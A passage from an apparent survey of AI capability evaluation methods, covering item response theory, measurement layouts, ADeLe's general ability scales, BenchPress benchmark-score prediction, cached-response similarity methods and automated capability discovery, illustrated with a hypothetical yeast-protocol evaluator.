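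*Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) uses ability estimates to forecast how performance improves with more computing power. Truong and colleagues found that θ rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training computation. Researchers can therefore estimate θ for small models, extend the line, and use the calibrated items to predict how a larger model will score. Truong and colleagues tested this on 6,612 training checkpoints, using 50 questions per benchmark. On seven of the ten benchmarks, their method matched or beat conventional forecasts at predicting which training data would produce the better large model. They attribute its failure on the other three to questions that were too similar in difficulty and discrimination to tell the models apart.

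They also replaced right-or-wrong answers with probabilities, such as the share of repeated attempts that succeed. In a simulation using a simplified model where all items discriminate equally, probabilities from two test takers were enough to recover the item difficulties almost perfectly, while right-or-wrong answers required at least 64. But the simulated probabilities had a typical error of only 0.01. An evaluator who can see only the answers would have to repeat an evenly matched probe about 2,500 times to measure its success rate that precisely, so using fewer test takers could require far more queries.

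### What the models assume

A single number for ability makes sense only if one ability explains most of the differences in the answers. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) argues that this assumption may be more reasonable for language models than for people, because the models share a training objective, predicting internet text, which may dominate their performance on many different tests. Li and colleagues found that a single ability fitted the answers acceptably or well within each of their five benchmarks. Hofmann and colleagues' results suggest a limit, since one ability covering all six of their benchmarks worked worse than a separate ability for each, although statistical models with several abilities also did worse. So one number for unit conversion is plausible, but the evaluator would need good evidence before using it for scheduling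 as well.

The formulas also treat the answers as independent once ability is taken into account. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Latency-Response Theory Model*, sent each question separately to the more than 80 models they tested, so no conversation carried over between questions. This doesn't ensure independence because, as *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) notes, the problem isn't memory. If five probes use the same yeast protocol and the system misreads its table, it may fail all five even if it never sees two of them together. The formulas then treat the failures as five pieces of evidence about ability when there is closer to one. Using five different protocols would reduce the problem.

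Xu and colleagues use another kind of dependence, between a model's ability and the length of its reasoning. Among the models they tested, those with greater ability tended to write longer reasoning before answering. Their statistical model includes this correlation, so it uses both the answers and the length of the reasoning to estimate ability. The correlation comes from the group of models used for fitting, so applying it to a system trained to reason briefly would be risky.

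Item parameters have to mean the same thing for a new system as for the models used in calibration. Psychologists use the term differential item functioning when an item is unusually hard or easy for one group after allowing for the group's overall ability. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) looks for this in translated benchmarks by checking whether a question becomes harder in another language by more than that language's general difficulty would explain. Access to a calculator could cause the same problem in the yeast probes. It would make long multiplications easy without helping the system decide which units to use, so difficulties calibrated on systems without calculators would mislead the evaluator.

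Li and colleagues tested this on ARC, a set of school science questions. They left all 321 models of the Mixtral family out of the calibration and then estimated their abilities. With a target standard error of 0.1, the average error was 0.091, compared with 0.084 for test models chosen at random. When they calibrated on models released before May 2024 and tested later ones, the average error rose to 0.126. Balkır and colleagues also tested three unfamiliar families, and adaptive ranking remained the best method on average, with a τ of 0.76. The fixed set of items ranked the models perfectly on five of the nine combinations but in roughly reverse order on the two that used TruthfulQA. These results are encouraging for new families of broadly similar language models, but they are weaker evidence about a system with new tools or a different way of reasoning. Truong and colleagues warn that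 difficulties calibrated under one set-up may not carry over to another.

Very capable systems cause a more basic problem. Hofmann and colleagues note that if none of the calibration models solved a group of items, the fitted model assigns them all the same maximum difficulty. A stronger system quickly reaches those items, but their difficulty estimates don't show which are harder. If the system is far beyond the whole test, every answer is predictable and so adds little information. For a system three units above the hardest items, with *a* = 1.5, reaching a standard error of 0.30 would take about 460 probes instead of 20. New, harder items would help, but they would also need calibrating.

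Calibration is a lot of work for anyone who wants to map only one system. Balkır and colleagues estimate that on their datasets it starts to save more work than it takes after about 70 model evaluations. Hofmann and colleagues and Li and colleagues have published their calibrated items for other evaluators to reuse, but those items don't cover yeast protocols. To calibrate her own probes, the evaluator could first run them on a range of earlier models. Alternatively, she could rate the demands of each probe in advance, as ADeLe does. The difficulty estimates would then depend less on which models were tested and more on the quality of the ratings.

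## How can several abilities be told apart?

A single ability estimate works when all the probes draw mainly on one ability. Larger tasks usually draw on several, so a failure can have several causes. If the system fails to rebuild the yeast schedule after the incubator breaks, it may have misread the protocol, miscounted the days or overlooked a constraint.

A task from Burden and colleagues shows how to narrow down the cause. An agent must fetch a reward from behind a wall, which requires memory, navigation over ramps, and object permanence (knowing that an object still exists when it is out of sight).

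Suppose the agent fails, and the evaluator believes that exactly one of these abilities is weak but has no idea which. Suppose also that an agent passes a probe 90% of the time if it is strong in the ability tested and 10% of the time if it is weak. Two further probes change the probabilities as follows:

| Result | Weak memory | Weak navigation | Weak object permanence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails the hidden-reward task | 33% | 33% | 33% |
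| Then passes a memory probe | 5% | 47% | 47% |
| Then passes a navigation probe | 9% | 9% | 82% |

Burden and colleagues call this triangulation. The agent never took a separate test of object permanence, and the evaluator inferred the weakness by showing that other explanations were unlikely. Her conclusion depends on having considered the right explanations. If the agent failed because it avoids walls of a certain colour, and she hadn't considered that, she would wrongly attribute the failure to poor object permanence.

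Control tasks reduce this risk. Burden and colleagues' battery includes tasks with similar ramps and hazards in which the reward stays visible, for example behind transparent objects. An agent that succeeds at these tasks but fails when the walls are opaque probably has no trouble with the ramps. Transparent walls also remove the need to remember where the reward is, so the evaluator still needs the memory probe.

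### Measurement layouts

Burden and colleagues turn this reasoning into a statistical model called a measurement layout. It uses formulas called linking functions to calculate the agent's chance of success from the features of each task, such as the distance to the reward, and a profile of the agent. The profile contains the agent's ability levels, its biases (such as a preference for turning right) and a noise level for behaviour that nothing else explains.

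For a simple task with a visible reward, the layout is

navigation = σ(*N* − distance × (1 + ½ × behind) + bias × side)

vision = σ(*V* − smallness)

P(success) = (1 − noise) × navigation × vision + noise × ν

Here *N* and *V* are the agent's navigation and visual abilities, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function from item response theory. "Behind" is 1 if the reward starts behind the agent, 0.5 if it starts to one side and 0 if it starts in front. "Side" is −1 for left and 1 for right. The constant ν depends on the agent's average performance.

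Suppose an unbiased agent has a navigation ability of 3 and the reward is 2 units away. If the reward is in front, the navigation term is σ(3 − 2), or 0.73. If it is behind, the effective distance is 3 and the term falls to 0.50. Ability and distance are in the same unit, so an evaluator can read an ability of 3 as the effective distance at which navigation has a 50% chance of success.

The evaluator doesn't know the profile at first, so she uses the model to infer it from the results. A program starts with a wide range of possible abilities, biases and noise levels, and gives more weight to the combinations that best explain the agent's passes and failures. This produces an estimate and a margin of error for each part of the profile. She can then enter the features of a new task into the model to calculate the agent's chance of success.

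Unlike the calibration in the previous section, this approach needs no results from other agents. But the evaluator needs many varied tasks for each agent and must know the domain well enough to write the linking functions.

### Abilities that multiply and abilities that add

Good navigation is no use to an agent that can't see the reward. When a task requires every ability in this way, the abilities are non-compensatory, and the layout multiplies their chances of success. Suppose an agent passes memory probes with probability 0.95, navigation probes with probability 0.90 and the hidden-reward task with probability 0.10. If *x* stands for whatever else the task requires,

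0.95 × 0.90 × *x* = 0.10

so *x* is about 0.12. Object permanence is the obvious candidate, but *x* also absorbs anything else that the two sets of probes missed, including any difficulty in combining the skills. The calculation assumes that failures of memory and navigation are independent and that the probes are as demanding as the full task. If the memory probes last two seconds and the reward stays hidden for ten, some of the missing performance may be memory after all.

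The precision of this estimate depends on the number of attempts. If the 0.10 comes from 2 successes in 20 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the full task's success rate runs from about 0.01 to 0.32, so *x* could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.37. Even 0.37 is far below 0.90, so the agent still has a serious weakness outside memory and navigation.

Other abilities can compensate for one another. To choose a temperature for the yeast, a system could recall a suitable one from its training or find it in the protocol. Adding such abilities lets a surplus in one offset a shortfall in the other. Suppose one ability exceeds what the task demands by 3 units and the other falls short by 3. Multiplying the separate chances of success gives 0.95 × 0.05, or about 5%. Adding the differences gives σ(3 − 3), or 50%.

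The yeast evaluator can find out which model fits by blocking one route to the answer at a time. She could delete the temperature from the protocol, so that the system has to recall it, and then restore the temperature but invent a yeast strain, so that the system has to read it. If the system passes the original probe whenever it passes either version, the abilities compensate for each other. Abilities can also compensate only partly, and Burden and colleagues allow for this with a kind of average.

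### How well triangulation works

Burden and colleagues applied the simple layout to 68 entrants in the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition for agents that search for rewards in a 3D arena. They used 69 of its tasks and knew nothing about how the agents worked. Two entrants, Redstone Blockchain AI and jinrohs, had almost the same success rate but different profiles:

| Agent | Success rate | Navigation (0 to 5.3) | Vision (0 to 1.9) |
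|---|---|---|---|
| Redstone Blockchain AI | 58% | 1.84 ± 0.68 | 1.55 ± 0.30 |
| jinrohs | 57% | 2.98 ± 1.10 | 1.02 ± 0.42 |

Redstone seems better at seeing small rewards, and jinrohs at reaching distant ones. But the ± figures are standard deviations, and each difference between the agents is only about one standard deviation once the uncertainty in both estimates is included. The 69 passes and failures therefore suggest a difference between these two agents but don't establish it.

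The profiles did help with prediction. The researchers held back a fifth of the tasks, estimated each profile from the rest and predicted the missing results. They repeated this 15 times. For agents that succeeded on 20% to 70% of the tasks, these predictions were more accurate than using the agent's average success rate for every task. Agents that nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed had little variation to predict.

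Nobody knew the entrants' true abilities, so the researchers also tested a more complex layout, with seven abilities including object permanence and memory, on 30 simulated agents. One team chose the agents' strengths and weaknesses, and another team, which didn't know what these were, tried to infer them from the results. The second team's descriptions were right in about 75% of cases. The team was especially good at diagnosing agents that had object permanence but failed because of a specific weakness, such as being unable to cross ramps.

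It missed the "fraudsters", two agents that went to the place where they had last seen the reward. This rule works on most of the tasks without object permanence. It fails on tasks modelled on an experiment with chicks. In these tasks, the reward rolls out of sight while the lights are off, and following the rule leads the agent into lava. The battery had only 36 of these tasks that tested object permanence, compared with 359 of another type, so the fraudsters' successes outweighed their failures. An evaluator who suspects a shortcut should therefore write more probes on which the shortcut and the real ability lead to different answers.

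The layout also gave wrong estimates when it lacked a relevant feature. One simulated agent had object permanence only on tasks that involved choosing between cups. The layout didn't record task type, so the team concluded that the agent lacked object permanence and struggled with platforms. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error for object permanence was 0.28 across all 30 agents, but 0.13 for the 13 agents whose behaviour depended only on features in the layout.

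### General scales instead of custom formulas

Writing a layout for every kind of yeast task would take a lot of expert time. ADeLe avoids this by rating every question on the same general scales. Its paper, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.

Eleven of ADeLe's 18 scales cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and working out what other people believe. Five cover areas of knowledge, such as natural science. The other two cover things that make a question harder without requiring more ability or knowledge. Atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have appeared somewhere a model may have memorised it from, such as a textbook or the internet. Volume reflects how long the task takes. For example, a system that gets each simple sum right 95% of the time will get ten in a row right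 only about 60% of the time, although ten sums require no more mathematical ability than one. A separate measure covers how hard the answer is to guess.

Each scale has a rubric that describes levels from 0 to 5+, with three example questions for each level. In a well-known psychology test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it. This question might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A puzzle about whether all A are B might rate 4 for logical reasoning and 0 for understanding other minds.

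The levels are meant to be comparable across scales. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) gives the rule of thumb as

*L* = log_B(√*B* / *p*)

where *p* is the share of people who would answer correctly. With *B* = 10, each level is ten times rarer than the one below, so about one person in 300 could answer a level-3 question and one in 3,000 could answer a level-4 question. The ADeLe team used this as a guide when writing the rubrics and left a proper calibration to later work. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* tries to anchor the levels in human populations, which means accounting for differences in schooling, health and language, among other things.

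The ADeLe team also intends the levels to work as ratios, so that level 4 is twice as demanding as level 2. Doubling the demand would then halve the log-odds of success, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. This can't hold along the whole curve. Repeated doubling would lower an 80% chance of success to 67% and then 59%, but never below 50%, whereas every fitted curve drops below 50% once the demand exceeds the model's ability. Saying that one model can handle higher levels than another is therefore safer than saying it has twice the ability.

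### From ratings to an ability profile

GPT-4o applied the rubrics to ADeLe's whole 63-task battery, producing about 290,000 ratings. The team then ran 15 models on the items and drew a characteristic curve for each model on each scale, showing how its success rate fell as the demand level rose. The model's ability score on that scale is roughly the demand level at which the curve crosses 50%.

Most items make several demands at once, so the team had to keep other demands from dominating each curve. For natural-science knowledge, they used only items on which no other demand had a higher level. This left 3,785 items for Llama-3.1-405B, which got 62% of them right and had an estimated ability of 4.3. Repeating the hardest items 500 times would have lowered its average score below 40%, but its estimated ability would still have been 4.3 because its success rate at each level would not have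 changed.

Profiles can explain results that look contradictory. One of the DeepSeek models, a distilled version of Qwen with 14 billion parameters, scored about 4.5 on quantitative reasoning, 4.3 on logical reasoning and 4.2 on inductive reasoning. Its results varied widely on four benchmarks that supposedly test mathematical reasoning:

| Benchmark | Correct answers | What the items require |
|---|---|---|
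| GSM8K | 90.5% | Little reasoning, typically at levels 0 to 2 |
| OlymMATH Easy | 61.8% | More reasoning |
| GPQA | 59.1% | Less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy, but much more scientific knowledge |
| OlymMATH Hard | 13.3% | Reasoning at around levels 4 and 5 |

The OlymMATH results differ mainly because of reasoning. Gaps in the model's knowledge better explain why it scored lower on GPQA than on OlymMATH Easy. Someone comparing only the percentages could mistake those gaps for poor reasoning.

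Among the 15 models, larger models generally knew more, while reasoning models did better at logic and quantitative problems. Reasoning models also did better at picking out relevant information and understanding other minds, although only around 300 items in the battery tested the latter.

The team found the same confusion in existing benchmarks. They called a benchmark sensitive to an ability if its items averaged at least level 2 on that scale and varied enough in level, and specific if its items averaged below level 2 on every ability it wasn't supposed to test. None of the 20 benchmarks in the battery met both standards. MedCalcBench, for instance, is meant to test medical calculation but mostly tests whether a model can find the relevant details in a patient's notes. The yeast evaluator could make the same mistake if she buried her unit conversions in a long protocol.

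ADeLe doesn't separate abilities completely, though. Suppose a question about yeast rates 4 for logical reasoning and 3 for natural-science knowledge, and the system reasons very well but knows little biology. The system will probably fail. Because logical reasoning is the higher demand, the failure will lower its reasoning score and won't count towards its knowledge score. A measurement layout that multiplied the two abilities could attribute the failure to knowledge, if other items had shown how well the system reasons.

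### Predicting results on new items

The profile gives a rough idea of which tasks a model can do. For its main prediction tests, the ADeLe team instead trained a separate classifier for each of the 15 models. Each classifier took an item's 18 demand levels and its guessability as input, and learned from the model's earlier results which combinations led to failure.

The team compared these classifiers with two that used the text of the question. One was a Llama model fine-tuned to predict success, and the other used averages of numerical representations of the words. The table gives the AUROC, with the calibration error (the average gap between predicted and actual success rates) in brackets. Both figures are averages across models, with stronger models given more weight.

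| Items to predict | Demand levels | Fine-tuned Llama | Word averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 (0.01) | 0.84 (0.04) | 0.81 (0.03) |
| Items from unfamiliar tasks | 0.81 (0.02) | 0.79 (0.08) | 0.74 (0.05) |

When the team left entire benchmarks out of the training data, the demand-based classifiers had an AUROC of 0.75 and a calibration error of 0.04, and the other two methods deteriorated much more. The demand levels were therefore most useful on unfamiliar material, where an evaluator would most need them. Once GPT-4o had rated the items, training a demand-based classifier took about 4 seconds on a laptop processor, while fine-tuning Llama took around 300 hours on a specialised chip.

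The figure of about 88% accuracy in Microsoft's summary appears to be the AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o, the most predictable of the 15 models, on familiar tasks. An AUROC of 0.88 doesn't mean that 88% of the predictions were right, and the average for unfamiliar benchmarks is considerably lower.

The decline on unfamiliar benchmarks was mostly in reasoning models. According to the 2025 version of *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, AUROCs for these models fell by 0.05 to 0.11, compared with 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. The team suggests that the battery had too few very hard items to show where the strongest models fail, and that its benchmarks covered too few combinations of demands.

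Good calibration would let the yeast evaluator forecast how many of 100 new probes her system will pass, though not which ones. But she would first need the system's results on a large set of rated items. The ADeLe team built a smaller battery, ADeLe-Light, by removing most items with similar demands, and it produced nearly the same ability profiles as the full battery.

### What newer models changed

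By 2026, researchers had ability profiles for 21 models, and at least one model had scored above 5 on every scale. Microsoft reports that reasoning models such as GPT-5 improved at interpreting what users want as well as at logic and mathematics, but they still performed worse as tasks became more demanding.

Scores above 5 are extrapolations. The rubrics stop at 5+, the battery has very few good items at that level, and the best models still solve many of them. To fit a curve, the ADeLe team assumed that every model would fail completely at level 20 and gave this assumption half the total weight. A very strong model's score therefore depends heavily on the assumption and on how often the model gets questions wrong that are well below its ability. A score of 5.8 is good evidence that the battery is too easy for a model, but it only weakly supports ranking that model above one that scores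 5.5.

The ADeLe team proposes adding harder items and extending the rubrics. Old models would probably fail the new items, so their scores should hardly change. In item response theory, by contrast, refitting after adding models or items can change every model's scores. ADeLe's scales have no upper limit, but people still have to write the level 6 questions.

### Human categories, machine ratings and overlapping demands

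ADeLe's categories come partly from human psychology, which might be a poor guide to how an AI system works. The ADeLe team replies that it also drew on research into animals and AI, and that it doesn't assume humans and AI systems have the same structure of abilities. It treats two abilities as distinct if many tasks could conceivably require a lot of one but little of the other, even if people who are good at one tend to be good at the other. ADeLe's scales also predicted results better than two alternative classifications, including Bloom's taxonomy, a set of learning levels widely used in education.

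This reply shows that the scales describe different demands, but not that a model meets those demands with different abilities. The prediction results don't show this either, because six of the scales predicted about as well as the full set. Rarity among humans can also be a poor guide to difficulty for a model. Few people know an obscure historical date, but a model may have read it many times. This might explain why the social-science knowledge scale had the flattest curves, meaning that its demand level did the least to separate successes from failures.

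GPT-4o rated the items, and its ratings could be wrong. To check them, five people rated 900 items, with three people rating each one, and discussed large disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where anything above 0.7 usually counts as good. Before the discussion, the people's agreement with one another averaged 0.83. Ratings by another model, DeepSeek-V3, agreed with the human consensus almost as well and led to similarly good predictions. Ratings by a much smaller Llama model agreed less well and led to worse predictions.

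That is reasonable evidence that the ratings aren't peculiar to GPT-4o. But the five people were all authors of the paper, so their agreement doesn't show that outsiders would interpret the rubrics the same way. They also found some of the hardest items beyond their expertise, and these items matter most for strong models. The yeast evaluator should have a biologist check a sample of the ratings, especially for specialised protocols.

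The most serious problem in telling abilities apart is that items that demand more of one ability tend to demand more of others too. In ADeLe's battery, the scale for learning and abstraction correlated above 0.8 with the scales for critical thinking and logical reasoning. The team says that most of the other correlations were low or moderate, and that the correlations partly reflect its choice of existing benchmarks. It argues that even with a correlation of 0.8, some items can be high on one scale and low on the other, and it recommends adding items that make only a few demands.

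However, the test has to include such items. If every yeast probe that requires difficult planning also contains a long protocol, no statistical method can show whether the system failed at planning or reading. The evaluator could fix this by writing four versions of the scheduling probe, pairing a short or long protocol with few or many constraints. A system that fails only when there are many constraints probably has trouble with planning, and one that fails only when the protocol is long probably has trouble with reading. A system that fails only the version with both a long protocol and many constraints can handle either demand alone but not both together.

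## Can the unmeasured parts of the map be filled in?

No evaluator can run every test, so every capability map has gaps. If other systems have already taken a missing test, the evaluator can try to predict the score from the scores she has. In other cases nobody has thought to test the ability, so she has nothing to predict from and has to search for such abilities.

### Predicting one benchmark from others

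Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Only 2,604 of the 11,172 cells (23.3%) contained a score. Their program, BenchPress, predicts the missing scores.

Missing scores can be filled in only if scores on different benchmarks are related. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested this by taking blocks of the table with no gaps and looking for factors, which are underlying patterns that together reproduce the scores. Two factors explained more than 90% of the variation among models in every block. But the blocks were small, ranging from 42 models on 4 benchmarks to 6 models on 13. Five factors are enough to explain every difference among six models, so it isn't very surprising that two explain most of them. Better evidence is that predictions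 of hidden scores were most accurate with two factors and got worse with more.

The main factor looks like general capability, because models that score high on it tend to do better on every benchmark. The second factor separates coding and long documents from web search and competition mathematics. Most of the table's information about a typical model is therefore how good it is overall and which of these two groups of tasks it is relatively better at.

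BenchPress fills in the table in four steps:

1. Convert each percentage score *s* to log-odds, log(*s* / (100 − *s*)). This stretches the scale near 0 and 100, so that going from 90% to 95% counts for more (0.75) than going from 50% to 55% (0.20). Scores that aren't percentages stay as they are.
2. Rescale each benchmark so that its known scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
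3. Fit the formula below to the known scores and use it to predict the missing ones.
4. Convert the predictions back to the original scale.

The formula is

prediction = overall average + model offset + benchmark offset + *u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂

The model offset is how far the model's known scores are above or below average. The two *u* values describe the model and the two *v* values describe the benchmark. The program alternates between finding the best model values with the benchmark values fixed and finding the best benchmark values with the model values fixed. A penalty on large values stops it from overfitting to a few scores.

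Suppose a model scores on average 0.8 standard deviations above the others on the benchmarks it has taken. It is relatively stronger at mathematics, so for a coding benchmark it hasn't taken, the *u* and *v* terms add up to −0.2. After the rescaling, the overall average and the benchmark offset are both zero, so the predicted score is 0.6 standard deviations above that benchmark's average. If the average is 0.4 in log-odds and the standard deviation is 1, the predicted log-odds are 1.0, which is a score of 73%.

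### How good the predictions are

Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores and used BenchPress to predict them from the rest. The median error was 4.6 percentage points, and a few predictions were much further off. When two models' true scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points, BenchPress ranked them correctly 92% of the time. These predictions are accurate enough to help decide which benchmarks to run, but too rough to show that a system is just below a safety threshold.

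Some of the error comes from the scores themselves. The table mixes developers' own reports with independent results, and running the same benchmark with different testing software can change a score by more than five points. BenchPress predicts the score someone would probably publish, which may differ from the score a controlled test would produce.

The researchers also looked for a small set of benchmarks that would predict the others. The best five were GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, MMLU-Pro, Codeforces and ARC-AGI-1, which cover academic questions, programming contests and visual puzzles. Predictions from these five had a median error of 3.93 points, compared with 4.55 for a cheaper set of five. Both figures understate the error for a new model, because the researchers chose the benchmarks using the same scores they were predicting and counted the five known scores as having zero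 error. Five benchmarks can contain thousands of questions, so this is a much larger test than five of the yeast evaluator's probes.

A stricter test used 27 newly released models. For each one, BenchPress learned only from models released earlier, plus a few randomly chosen scores from the new model. The typical model's median error was 9.20 points with one score revealed, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten. The revealed scores again counted as errors of zero, which lowers the median more as more scores are revealed. If a model has 31 known scores and the researchers reveal ten, the median of all 31 errors is only the sixth-smallest of the 21 errors on unrevealed scores. At least part of the improvement from 4.83 to 2.57 therefore comes from counting revealed scores as zero errors.

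A language model can make similar predictions. Given the scores of five similar models, GPT-5.5 had a median error of 3.50 points, compared with 4.63 for BenchPress on the same cells. When the researchers hid the names of the models and benchmarks, its error rose to 4.70. GPT-5.5 may have memorized published scores, which wouldn't help it predict the scores of a system that nobody has written about.

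BenchPress's errors differed about fortyfold between the easiest and hardest models to predict. Predictions were better when the table contained another model with a very similar pattern of scores, when more of the target model's own scores were known, and when the table included recent models. In one test, the researchers predicted scores for the newest third of the models from three known scores each, and learning from the middle third worked better than learning from the oldest third. A benchmark's scores were easier to predict when the table contained another benchmark whose scores rose and fell with them, but sharing a topic made no detectable difference.

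These patterns can help an evaluator decide which predictions to accept. Zeng and Papailiopoulos trained a separate program to estimate the risk of each prediction, based partly on how much different prediction methods disagreed. The 20% of predictions it rated safest had a median error of 1.83 points. An evaluator could provisionally accept those and use her testing budget on the others.

None of this can predict a skill that has no column in the score table. BenchPress's table includes only benchmarks with scores from at least eight models, and no published benchmark covers the yeast evaluator's protocols. She would have to run her probes on several other models before she could predict her own system's result.

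### Comparing answers instead of scores

A score leaves out most of what a model wrote. Two models can both get 60% on a medical exam while giving very different answers, and those differences may help predict how each will do on the remaining questions. Helm, Johnson and Priebe (2026), in *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses*, use saved answers from earlier models whose full benchmark scores are known:

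1. Ask the new model a few of the benchmark's questions.
2. Convert each answer, including the saved ones, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. For multiple-choice questions, the numbers simply record the chosen option.
3. Calculate the distance between every two models from their answers to the same questions.
4. Give each model a position in an eight-dimensional space that matches these distances as closely as possible, much as someone could draw a map of towns from a table of the distances between them.
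5. Fit a formula that predicts the earlier models' scores from their positions, and apply it to the new model.

The evaluator never has to mark the new model's answers, which would save money if marking them required a biologist.

The researchers tested the method on about 95 models. When predicting a model's score, they left out all the other models in its family. The table compares the method's average error, in percentage points, with the error from just marking the same few answers.

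| Questions asked | Medical exam, marking | Medical exam, similarity | Mathematics, marking | Mathematics, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.9 | 11.7 | 35.3 | 14.7 |
| 4 | 17.7 | 9.7 | 16.7 | 10.5 |
| 16 | 8.7 | 6.6 | 7.9 | 8.2 |
| 64 | 4.3 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 7.0 |

The advantage with one question is less impressive than it looks, because one marked answer on the medical exam can only give a score of 0 or 100, and guessing the average score for every model would have given an error of 13.1 points. With four questions, the method was clearly better than both marking and guessing the average. With 64 mathematics questions, marking was much better than the method.

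This method requires all the models to have answered the same questions, and often they haven't. Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, examined a public collection of results in which 59% of the pairs of models had no benchmark in common. Their extension of the method also compares answers to different questions, giving more weight to a comparison when the questions are similar. For example, it could compare one model's answer about diluting a sugar solution with another model's answer about diluting a salt solution.

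The extension can also predict a score on a benchmark the model hasn't taken. With 10 models, its average error was 12.0 points, compared with 13.9 for the kind of matrix completion BenchPress uses. With 93 models, the errors were almost the same, at 10.4 and 10.5. The answers therefore seem to help most when there are few other models to learn from. But the researchers hid results at random for this test. Developers choose which results to publish, so a score that is really missing may be lower than the known scores suggest.

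### The choice of questions

All these comparisons depend on asking questions that different models answer differently. Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026), in *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*, trained 100 variants of a small Qwen model on posts from Yahoo Answers. Only half the variants saw posts about politics and government. They then tried to tell the two groups apart from their answers alone. However many questions they asked, political questions worked much better than questions on topics that none of the variants had trained on, though the unrelated questions still did better than chance.

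If a randomly chosen question has probability ρ of revealing nothing about a difference between models, the probability that *m* such questions all reveal nothing is ρ^*m*. If ρ is 0.5, seven questions bring that probability below 1%. If ρ is 0.9, ten questions miss the difference 35% of the time, and it takes 44 to get below 1%. The researchers' formula adds one such term for each way the models differ, and assumes there are enough models whose group is already known.

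An evaluator may not know in advance which questions are informative. Helm, Ohata and Priebe choose the questions on which known models' answers differ most, and these separated the groups better. But this method can't identify questions that would reveal a new ability. If no earlier model can diagnose a contaminated yeast culture from its growth curve, they may all give similar wrong answers, and the question will look uninformative.

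### Systems stronger than those before them

Evaluators most need predictions for new systems, which are often better than anything tested before. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared how well 11 methods handle this case on 19 benchmarks. Each method had the full results of some known models and the target model's answers to 50 questions. One test split the models at random into known models and targets. The other used the weakest half as the known models and the top 30% as the targets.

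Some of the methods use anchor points, a technique from 2023 that started much of the work on very small test sets. It groups questions that the same models tend to pass or fail and keeps one central question from each group. A model's estimated score is its average on those questions, weighted by group size. Later versions replace the average with item response theory or with a regression, a formula fitted to the known models' results.

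The table gives the average error in percentage points for some of the methods.

| Method | Targets similar to known models | Targets stronger than known models |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage correct on random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression on random questions | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Anchor points, weighted average | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Anchor points, regression | 3.6 | 13.4 |
| Anchor points, item response theory | 3.3 | 4.7 |
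| AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The regressions predicted scores well for models similar to the weak ones they had learned from, but badly for stronger models, where answers to a few questions related differently to the full score. Asking more questions hardly helped. With 200 random questions, the regression was still off by 11.1 points on average, compared with 2.0 for the plain percentage correct. Item response theory was much more accurate than the regressions on stronger models, but no more accurate than the plain percentage.

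Only AIPW (augmented inverse propensity weighting) beat the plain percentage in both tests. It starts from the target model's score on the random questions and uses the known models to correct for an unusually easy or hard sample:

estimate = sample score + (1 − *n*/*N*) × (predicted score on the other questions − predicted score on the sample)

Here *n* is the number of questions asked and *N* is the number in the benchmark. Suppose a model gets 60% on 50 questions out of 1,000. A formula based on earlier models' results predicts 55% on those 50 questions and 65% on the other 950, which suggests the sample was harder than the benchmark as a whole. The correction is the 10-point difference multiplied by 0.95, the fraction of questions not asked. This adds 9.5 points, so the estimate is 69.5%. If the earlier models are a poor guide, the correction is less useful, but the estimate still approaches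 the true score as the sample grows.

The benefit is modest. For stronger models, AIPW with 50 questions reduced the average error from 4.6 to 4.0 points. Asking 100 random questions without using other models reduced it to 3.1, so asking more questions is usually the better option when an evaluator can do so.

BenchPress's results on new releases look more encouraging than this, but the tests differ. BenchPress could use data from every model in its table released before the target, including some that were probably almost as good, whereas Zhang and colleagues deliberately left a gap between the known models and the targets. The two results are compatible if small improvements over known systems are fairly predictable and large ones are not.

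An unusual ability is harder to predict than a general improvement. Suppose a developer trains a system on fermentation, and it becomes exceptionally good at rescuing failed yeast cultures. If its scores on other benchmarks stay the same, BenchPress will predict the same score on a culture-rescue test as it did before the training. The prediction estimates how a typical system with those other scores would do, so it misses an ability that those scores don't reflect.

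That estimate is still useful if the evaluator also runs the test. If BenchPress predicts 40% and the system scores 75%, she has found something the rest of the map doesn't explain. The system might have a new ability, or it might have seen the answers in training. Either is a good reason to write more probes on the subject.

### Searching for untested abilities

To find abilities that nobody has listed, an evaluator needs a source of new tasks. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, have one language model, which they call the scientist, invent tasks for another, the subject. The same model can play both parts. The program keeps an archive of tasks, which starts with trivial ones such as repeating a greeting, and works as follows:

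1. Show the scientist a random selection of tasks from the archive.
2. Ask it to write a new kind of task as a computer program, with several examples, instructions for the subject and a way to score the answers. The scientist checks its program for errors and adjusts the difficulty to suit the subject.
3. Use embeddings to find the most similar tasks in the archive, and ask the scientist whether the new one is interestingly different. Discard it if not.
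4. Give the task to the subject several times. If there is a single right answer, the program checks it. Otherwise, GPT-4o judges the answer.
5. Add the task to the archive and return to step 1. A task that the subject consistently passes counts as a capability, and one that it consistently fails counts as a failure.

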